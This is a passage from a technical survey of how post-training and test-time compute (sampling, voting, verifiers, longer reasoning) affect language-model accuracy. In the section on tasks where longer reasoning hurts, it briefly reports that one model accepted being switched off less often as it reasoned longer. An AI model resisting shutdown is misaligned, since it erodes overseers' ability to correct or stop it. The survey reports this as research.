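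*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of original and post-trained models on three benchmarks for agents, which use tools over many turns. The original models often overtook the post-trained ones within 128 attempts, although post-training might be expected to matter more for agents because pretraining data contains few examples of such work. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the original Gemma 4 31B completed 87.6% of the tasks at least once, against 56% for the released version. The released version completed 26% of the tasks on every attempt, while the original completed none of them every time. These comparisons cover whole post-training pipelines, not reinforcement learning alone. The original models also had a special prompt and more lenient handling of tool calls, without which they did much worse on two of the three benchmarks.

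Reinforcement learning can therefore teach new combinations of skills under favourable conditions, but most of its measured benefit comes from making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Self-rewarding training is unlikely to do better, because its rewards contain less information about which answers are right.

### From mathematics to law, finance and medicine

A puzzle with eight people needs the same kind of reasoning as one with three. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger changes of task by comparing 18 released models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. The study covers reinforcement learning after pretraining in general, mostly with rewards from known answers or tests. The models closest to self-training are three versions of Absolute Zero.

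On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. Training on either mathematics or code improved accuracy in both. Models trained on one or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

The averages conceal very large differences, as the Absolute Zero models show.

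| Absolute Zero model | Change on code | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3B Coder | −6.3 points | +2.6 points |
| 7B Coder | +30.1 points | −23.3 points |
| 14B Coder | +25.0 points | +24.3 points |

Absolute Zero reports gains of only about 4 to 5 points on code for the same three models. Differences this large probably reflect, at least in part, how well each model handled the test's prompts and answer format. Another result supports this. A model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score about 33%, so most of the answers must have failed for reasons other than a lack of medical knowledge.

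In a more informative, controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues used 40,000 mathematics problems to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 points in mathematics but fell by 1.8 points in other domains. The same training raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in other domains, so training on mathematics does not always reduce accuracy elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics left their model's scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised training on worked solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points.

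## How does drawing many answers raise accuracy?

Parallel sampling helps only if at least one sample is correct and the system picks it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls the share of questions with at least one correct sample "coverage", also known as average pass@k.

Coverage far exceeds single-answer accuracy even for recent models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 points higher at pass@5 than at pass@1, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher.

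### Does a correct answer turn up?

Suppose each attempt at question $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so over $P$ questions

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big].$$

If a model gets a question right only 2% of the time, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including a right answer, because $1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$. For a set of questions, this chance has to be calculated for each question and then averaged. If the model has a 4% chance of getting each question right in half of the set and no chance in the other half, its average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) is still 2%. But the average chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts (pass@100) is 49%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

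Brown and colleagues measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per question, using models that are now old.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

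The weaker DeepSeek model seems to have overtaken the best system at the time, which fixed 43% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs in one attempt, but DeepSeek had 250 attempts and the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful ones. A programmer with a new bug would rarely have such tests. Some of Pythia's 57% on MATH is probably luck, since many of the answers are small whole numbers that a model can guess. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of thought behind correct answers and found more than 90% of them sound, but these came from a much stronger Llama 3 model on the easier GSM8K. On CodeContests, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

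Coverage rose smoothly in most of these experiments, and its negative logarithm fell roughly as a power law, $ak^{-b}$. This is odd because the chance that every attempt at a single question fails should fall exponentially, which is much faster. At $p=0.02$, that chance is 13% after 100 attempts and about two in a billion after 1,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of question difficulty. After many attempts, the model has solved all the easier questions, and nearly all the remaining failures come from questions with a tiny $p$. If the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure would be

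$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is a power law even though every question follows an exponential. More generally, they prove that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ when the density of questions near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then. A small $b$ means that many questions are very hard. With $b=0.3$, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve the remaining failures.

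The smooth curve therefore comes from the mixture of questions in a test, and a different mixture would give a different curve. This also lets researchers forecast coverage from the spread of single-attempt success rates. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve.

### Why voting levels off

The simplest way to choose an answer is by majority vote, which TTRL also uses as a training reward. Drawing more samples doesn't change which answer the model is most likely to give, so the accuracy of a majority vote over n samples (maj@n) levels off at the share of questions on which that answer is right.

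Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. As they went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting the final answer by a plain vote, by a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%.

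Buvanesh and colleagues give a real counterpart to the cookie problem. A question from HMMT, a competition for strong high-school students, asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. Of 128 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 45 gave the right answer, 1/576. Another 67 gave 576, the result of assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1. A single sample is therefore right 35% of the time, but a majority vote over many samples is almost never right.

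A weighted vote can select a minority answer if its samples look more reliable. *Chronos* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to score each sample by how the model's confidence changes over the last 2,048 tokens. The network learns which patterns go with correct solutions by training on older AIME problems with known answers. The vote then counts only the top-scoring tenth of the samples, weighted by score. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B with 128 samples. DeepConf is an earlier method that weights votes by average confidence.

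| Test | One sample | Plain vote | DeepConf | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.7 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 86.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 55.4 | 60.6 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.8 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 71.3 |

The gain over a plain vote is large on HMMT, though that is about four of the 30 problems, and it is close to zero on the other two tests. Another option is to improve the samples before counting them. In *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the model checks each of its answers and corrects those it judges wrong before the vote. *SETS* reports accuracy gains of up to 10.9% over alternatives such as plain voting.

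### Best-of-N and over-optimisation

In best-of-N, a verifier scores each of $N$ answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This method also works for essays and computer programs, where we can't count votes.

Choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for the verifier's mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but written in a way that earns the top score. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is about 1% with 10 samples, 63% with 1,000, and 99% with 5,000. With 5,000 samples, the system therefore returns a wrong answer almost every time, even if most of the samples are right.

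This is over-optimisation. It resembles a model learning to exploit its reward, except that here the search finds the flaw without any training. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, cite Gao and colleagues (2022), who showed that optimising against a learned reward can lower true performance. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's choices stopped improving at around 100 samples but did not get much worse with more.

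### The limit set by a faulty checker

Some verifiers only accept or reject, as a set of tests does for a program. The system can then keep sampling until an answer passes. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If it accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose each answer has a probability $p=0.02$ of being right, and a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction $f=0.05$ of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, on average 20 are right and all of them pass, along with 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 69 accepted answers, or 29%, are right. Drawing more answers raises the chance that at least one is right, to 87% after 100 samples, but it doesn't change the 29% chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer is right.

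The same checker does much less harm on easier questions.

| Share of answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right, $f=5\%$ | Accepted answers that are right, $f=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% |

Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit on HumanEval, the programming test from Chen, Tworek and colleagues. They sampled at least 200 programs per problem from each model, then ran those that passed the original tests on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

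The accepted programs of weaker models failed the extra tests more often. For several models, the accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let those models match it. Part of this effect follows from the formula, since a weaker model has a lower $p$. Most of it came from problems with poor tests, and better tests would raise the limit.

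Mistakes also do harm. If a right program is worth 1 and an accepted wrong one carries a penalty of $c$, accepting answers brings a gain on average only when more than $c/(1+c)$ of them are right. For $c=4$, that is 80%. With this penalty, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even without counting the computation used. Easy problems get a passing program within a few attempts, so the programs that pass later come mostly from hard problems, where false passes are more common. With smaller penalties, some models could benefit from many more attempts.

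A checker that rejects right answers does less damage than one that accepts wrong answers, because sampling can continue until a right answer passes. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected some correct solutions. Inconsistent tests are worse, because extra attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass by luck. The tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems could give different verdicts on the same program.

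### Scoring steps and searching a tree

Best-of-N spends as much on a solution that goes wrong in its second line as on a good one. A step-level verifier, often called a process reward model, scores unfinished solutions, so the system can drop bad ones early. The standard method is beam search:

1. The model writes the first step of several solutions.
2. The verifier scores each partial solution.
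3. The program keeps the few with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
4. The model continues each survivor in several different ways, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

Sequential Monte Carlo replaces the strict cut in step 3 with a random draw that favours high scores, so it sometimes keeps lower-scoring solutions. Both methods need the model to continue from a given piece of text, a feature that only some commercial providers offer, according to *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

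An error in a step score can permanently remove a good partial solution. If the verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly deleting the only good one at each of ten steps, that solution has only about a 60% chance of surviving to the end. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the Frontier* that the scores often measure something slightly different from what the search needs. A partial solution can score highly because a stronger model could have finished it, even though the model in use probably can't.

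Tran and colleagues keep every earlier partial solution in a pool so that the search can return to it. The program draws a random part of the pool and picks the highest-scoring partial solutions from that. If it always picked from the whole pool, it would never go back, because the partial solutions it has already chosen outscore the older ones. On several mathematics benchmarks, they report higher accuracy than strong search methods without backtracking for the same number of tokens.

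The model can also score its own partial solutions. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B start up to 128 solutions, compare them in small groups every 2,048 tokens, and drop the lowest-scoring quarter each time, for four rounds. On AIME 2024, this did about as well as DeepConf, which needs no extra judging. On LiveCodeBench, it beat the next-best method by 10 points. A verifier trained on mathematical steps did badly there, probably because it had not learned to judge code. The best use of compute also depends on how hard the question is.

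### How much of the gap has better selection closed?

Much of the progress since 2025 comes from comparing answers instead of scoring each one alone. A model that grades its answers separately tends to give most of them high marks. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which 12 of 16 answers scored 10 out of 10, although only four were right. The paper's method shows the model two answers at a time, in a tournament that pairs answers with similar records.

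On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 40.2% for a single answer to 63.9% with 16 candidates. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 SWE-bench Lite bugs and then chose one without running any code. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs, scoring each fix separately solved 28.3%, and comparing fixes in pairs solved 33.3%.

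Finer scores help too. Standard judge scores tied on 27% of comparisons in Terminal-Bench V2, according to Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. They replace the written score with the average over all the scores the judge might have given:

$$\text{score} = \sum_g p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $p(v_g)$ is the probability of score token $v_g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is its value. Suppose the judge would give one answer 15 with probability 0.6 and 16 with probability 0.4, and another answer 15 with probability 0.9 and 14 with probability 0.1. Both would normally get 15, but the averages are 15.4 and 14.9. On Terminal-Bench, using 20 score levels in this way raised the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

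After Kwok and colleagues added repeated checks and several grading criteria, the attempts they selected solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench V2. They also report that perfect selection would solve 98.9%, but that figure pools attempts from every system on the public leaderboard, so the 12-point difference doesn't measure how much their own selection missed.

Buvanesh and colleagues measured the gap on a single set of 128 answers per question. They split the answers at random into groups of four, had the model score the answers in each group together, and repeated this with new groups. They tested two models on mathematics, code and puzzles. The method's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the best earlier method on mathematics and puzzles, and about equal on code. It was still 14.3 points below pass@128 on average.

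The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers also grows with the number of candidates. When GPT-OSS-20B chose among its LiveCodeBench answers by tournament, the gap widened from about 5 points with 8 candidates to 11 with 128. The extra candidates included correct answers to more problems, but the model did not always select them.

To explain why more judging doesn't fix this, Buvanesh and colleagues split the judge's errors in two. Take one right and one wrong answer, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge scores the wrong one at least as high. Then

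$$q = \underbrace{q^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Averaging many judgments removes the variance by pushing $q$ towards 0 or 1. If the right answer scores higher on average, $q$ falls towards 0 and the error disappears, but if the wrong answer does, $q$ rises towards 1 and the judge becomes consistently wrong. After 20 rounds of scoring, bias made up 66% to 87% of the remaining error.

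The value of a second check also depends on whether the faulty checker's errors are random. If it passed a random 5% of wrong answers each time, a second check would cut that to 0.25%, and 89% of the accepted answers would be right instead of 29%. If it passes the same wrong answers every time, the second check changes nothing.

Comparing solutions reduces some of the bias. On the HMMT question, GPT-OSS-20B scored one wrong solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when it saw that solution alone, but 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 attempts when it saw it in random groups of four. A competing answer of 1/576 led it to detect that the numbers didn't have to be greater than 1. The best way to form the groups is less clear. On LiveCodeBench, Singh and colleagues got 76.3% with a tournament and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems, while Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs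 did at least as well with more candidates.

A system can also merge answers instead of choosing one. In recursive self-aggregation, the model reads a few of its answers, writes an improved one, and repeats this over several rounds. This can spread mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, starting with 128 answers instead of 8 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's final accuracy by 6 points while using about 16 times the compute. On one problem, 5.8% of the first answers tried to call a tool that the test didn't allow, and by the last round 40% did. Removing the lower-scoring half of the answers after each round stopped this spread and allowed larger pools to improve accuracy.

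A different judge may not share the bias of the model that wrote the answers. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's answers, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so the gain does not come only from using a different judge. Stronger models also have trouble choosing among their own answers on harder tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among its own eight attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, its accuracy levelled off 9 points below pass@8. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on coding and tool-use tasks with up to 16 attempts, even GPT-5 as an outside judge could not close this gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

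## When does longer reasoning help?

Parallel sampling rarely helps on a question that the model almost never gets right in a single attempt. Sequential reasoning might help, because it uses the extra tokens to extend one attempt, so each step can build on earlier ones.

### Why extra tokens can help

Once a model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps. Some problems require many intermediate results, which sets a minimum on how much the model must write. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates this minimum for zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. An 8×8 grid has 64 cells, so at about 100 tokens per deduction, filling it without a mistake takes about 6,400 tokens. A model limited to 2,000 tokens would have to skip most of the deductions.

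Longer reasoning also leaves room to catch mistakes and try other methods. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model often mark where it reconsiders what it has written. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) extracted the candidate solutions from the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On moderately hard puzzles, the model tended to try wrong solutions before reaching the right one. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

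### How models learn to reason for longer

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1, a model released in 2024 that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. A chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* shows its pass@1 on AIME rising smoothly with test-time compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* points out, accuracy rises linearly only while compute rises exponentially. In symbols,

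$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} C,$$

where $C$ is the compute per question and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. If $b$ were 20 points, going from 40% to 60% would take 10 times the compute, and going from 60% to 80% would take another 10 times, or 100 times the original amount. The line also has to flatten before it reaches 100%. The cost is noticeable in practice. On 400 puzzles from ARC Prize's own benchmark, o1 took 70 hours and GPT-4o took 30 minutes.

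DeepSeek published more about its training in 2025. It trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a set format, without worked examples. As training went on, the responses grew longer and pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Majority voting raised the score to 86.7%. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8%. Its training added chains of thought before the reinforcement learning, a reward for keeping to one language, and a further round of reinforcement learning on human preferences (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 also scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on science questions.

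R1-Zero's responses grew longer and more accurate during training, but this doesn't prove that the extra length caused the gain, because training also changed what the model wrote. For a fairer comparison, Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts the same total number of tokens, which the ordinary models could use for more attempts. The two had similar pass@k on MATH-500, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. This may be because harder problems need longer reasoning, or because contamination had helped the ordinary models on the older tests. Human competitors did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which counts somewhat against the explanation based on difficulty.

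### Forcing a model to stop or continue

To measure how reasoning length affects a single model, researchers need a way to control that length. Budget forcing is a simple method introduced with s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 worked examples. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the end-of-reasoning marker when the model reaches a token limit, which forces it to answer. To lengthen the reasoning, the program deletes that marker when the model produces it and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues reasoning. Adding "Wait" raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, but this is a difference of two problems out of 30 and could easily be due to chance.

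Forcing a model to stop or continue can give different results from letting it choose the length of its reasoning. A model cut off at 2,000 tokens may be halfway through a solution that it would have written more briefly if it had been given the limit, which makes short reasoning look worse than it has to be. Adding "Wait" to extend the reasoning may hint that the last answer was wrong and prompt the model to abandon a correct one.

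A model's training also affects whether it can use the extra tokens. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, after reinforcement learning with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens. The paper's experiment removed the model's final answer, added "Wait" up to four times, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The model wrote more, but the usual rise in accuracy with length did not return.

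### Where the gains run out

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing on s1-32B and on R1-32B, a smaller model distilled from R1. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Token limit | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
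| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

For R1-32B, doubling the token limit from 2,000 to 4,000 added 8.7 points, and doubling it again to 8,000 added 7.3. These similar gains per doubling are close to the pattern in the o1 chart, but the next doubling, to 16,000, added only 1.1 points. On MATH-500, the best limit ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

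Zhou and colleagues also conclude that reasoning beyond 12,000 tokens does harm, but the evidence is much weaker. R1-32B's drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. They say they sampled at temperature zero. With one answer per problem, scores could only move in steps of 1.7 points, so the figures must be averages of some kind that the paper doesn't explain. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a drop of about five questions.

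Their other evidence is a count of "flips", in which an answer changes from right to wrong or the reverse as the token limit rises. They report that harmful flips outnumber helpful ones from 7,000 tokens. But they define each count as all the flips between a given limit and 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as that limit rises and reach zero at 16,000. Instead, the count of harmful flips grows from 31 to 83, and it is still 83 at 16,000.

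The individual cases are more convincing. Zhou and colleagues read 80 harmful flips and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had reasoned that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. So overthinking happens, but it is less clear that it outweighs the benefits of longer reasoning on AIME.

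### Separating length from difficulty

To check whether budget forcing had caused the decline, Zhou and colleagues looked at answers R1-32B gave with no length imposed. Accuracy was 71.9% for answers under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000. This comparison can't show that greater length lowers accuracy, because models both write more and make more mistakes on hard questions.

When harder questions get longer answers, a model's long answers can be less accurate than its short ones even if longer reasoning helps. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right using 2,000 tokens each, and 30% of hard questions right using 10,000. If it would get only 10% of the hard questions right with 2,000 tokens, the extra reasoning has tripled its accuracy on them. This problem also affects *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which reports that errors on tests of reasoning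 about other people's beliefs cluster in the longest responses, most of all on the hardest test.

Gema and colleagues control for question difficulty in two ways. In one design, they ask the model to use different amounts of reasoning on the same questions. In the other, they let the model choose how much to reason, sample five answers to each question and rank them from shortest to longest. They then compare the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of the second shortest, and so on. Each group contains one answer to every question, so the groups are equally difficult.

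The ranking design still can't fully separate the eff
of length from the effect of an early mistake, because a model that makes one may spend thousands of tokens trying to resolve the resulting contradiction. Its long answer is less likely to be right, but stopping it sooner would not have helped. Interrupting a single line of reasoning at several points and asking for an answer each time would test the effect of length more directly, though it would bring back the problems of forcing.

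### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema and colleagues designed tasks to make accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer. They found no such drop on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, so their results show how longer reasoning can fail but don't measure how often it does.

In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code, and must answer how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, models were almost always right when the distraction was mathematical. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. When R1 chose its own length and the question had five distractors, accuracy was about 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. Models often considered the simple answer in their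 written reasoning and then returned to the distractors.

A second failure occurs when a question resembles a familiar problem. One question opens like the birthday paradox, with a room of people and a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models started on the complicated solution to the paradox. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

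In the third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

On zebra puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on whether the researchers or the models set the length. When Gema and colleagues requested different amounts of reasoning, the trends were mixed, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. When the models chose the length, the longest answers from Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate. In the shortest answers, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they often tested one hypothesis after another and questioned sound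 deductions.

More reasoning can also change the attitudes a model expresses. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% with little reasoning to 47% with a lot. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) later found the same kind of effect when it repeated the five-answer ranking on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on two benchmarks and higher accuracy on the other two. With misleading material in the prompt, it was associated with lower accuracy for every model and benchmark tested. The paper appeared in January 2026, so it doesn't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still have this weakness.

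### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning models could still solve four kinds of puzzle as the puzzles got larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved checkers and stacks of blocks.

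On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to generate fewer tokens, although most were far below their limit of 64,000. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

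Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three objections. The first was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models were marked wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The second was that long answers run into output limits. At 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. The third was that several models, when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

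Apple's revised paper drops the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but its main results don't depend on them. Most models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and began to collapse on the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. Lawsen concedes that these failures occur well below the output limit and that the program test had too few trials for firm statistics. That test also measures a different ability, because the code is probably common in training data and writing it doesn't require the model to keep track of the disks.

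Small slips adding up at a constant rate per move would not explain the collapse. If a model solves the 31-move puzzle 95% of the time and its error rate per move stays the same, it should solve the 255-move puzzle, with eight disks, about 66% of the time. R1 solved it 18.2% of the time, so errors must become more frequent on larger puzzles. Running R1 at temperature zero did not prevent the collapse.

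Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. It reliably solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. A puzzle's difficulty can depend on whether its solution repeats a simple routine and how many sequences of moves work, as well as on the solution's length.

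Lawsen was therefore right about the impossible puzzles, but output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks. On the Tower of Hanoi, these 2025 models struggled to carry out a method they already had. *LEAD* (2026) studies that weakness separately by putting the best strategy in the prompt and checking both the model's moves and the positions it outputs as their results.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

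Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, turn this distinction into a formula. A model first has to find a workable strategy for a proof and then has to carry it out. They divide the compute into blocks of 200,000 output tokens. If the model has a probability $\alpha$ of finding a strategy in each block, given that it has not yet found one, and a probability $\varepsilon(\ell)$ of finishing the proof within $\ell$ blocks of finding it, counting the block in which it does, its chance of success within $K$ blocks is

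$$s(K) = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha\,\varepsilon(K-j).$$

Each term covers the case in which the model spends $j$ blocks without finding a strategy, finds one in the next block, and has $K-j$ blocks, including that one, to finish. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, $\varepsilon(1) = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon(2) = 0.9$. A one-block attempt then succeeds with probability 0.10. At least one of two separate one-block attempts succeeds with probability 0.19, but a single two-block attempt succeeds with probability $0.2\times0.9 + 0.16\times0.5 = 0.26$. The longer attempt does better because the model can use the second block to finish a strategy it found in the first. If the model could always finish within one block, both approaches would have the same chance of success.

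The researchers estimated both parts without using the long runs they wanted to predict. They used short attempts to estimate the success rate for one block. They measured execution alone by giving the model a strategy of at most 25 words and letting it work for up to eight blocks. They made three runs on each of 57 problems, for a total of 171. Of these problems, 35 came from olympiads and selection tests held in 2026. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of successful runs. The simple forecast treats every block as a fresh attempt.

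| Model | One run of eight blocks, simple forecast | One run of eight blocks, two-part forecast | Two runs of four blocks, simple forecast | Two runs of four blocks, two-part forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The two-part forecast clearly helps only for Claude Opus 4.8. Given the strategy, that model finished 113 of 171 proofs in one block and 153 in eight, so it had a lot to gain from more time. GPT-5.5 finished 162 in the first block, so the second part of the formula could add little. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the method failed a further test with four runs of two blocks each, predicting 78.5 successes when there were 93.

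On the 35 fresh problems, finding the right strategy was a large part of the difficulty. In one block, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 45 of 105 attempts without help and in 73 when given the right strategy. Giving it a strategy meant for a different problem brought no improvement.

"Longer reasoning" here means rounds of criticism and revision in which the model could also run code, rather than one unbroken chain of thought. A run counted as successful once the model produced a correct proof, even if it later replaced that proof with a wrong one. The success curves therefore can't fall, so they can't show whether overthinking made the results worse.

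A separate experiment on the fresh problems suggests that past reasoning can hinder a model. Hasan and colleagues took runs that had failed after three blocks, supplied the strategy and allowed one more block. Muse Spark 1.2 then solved 17 of 71, compared with 34 when it had the strategy from the start and only one block. For Claude Opus 4.8 and the two GPT models, the earlier failed work made almost no difference.

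## How should test-time compute be allocated, and when does it beat a larger model?

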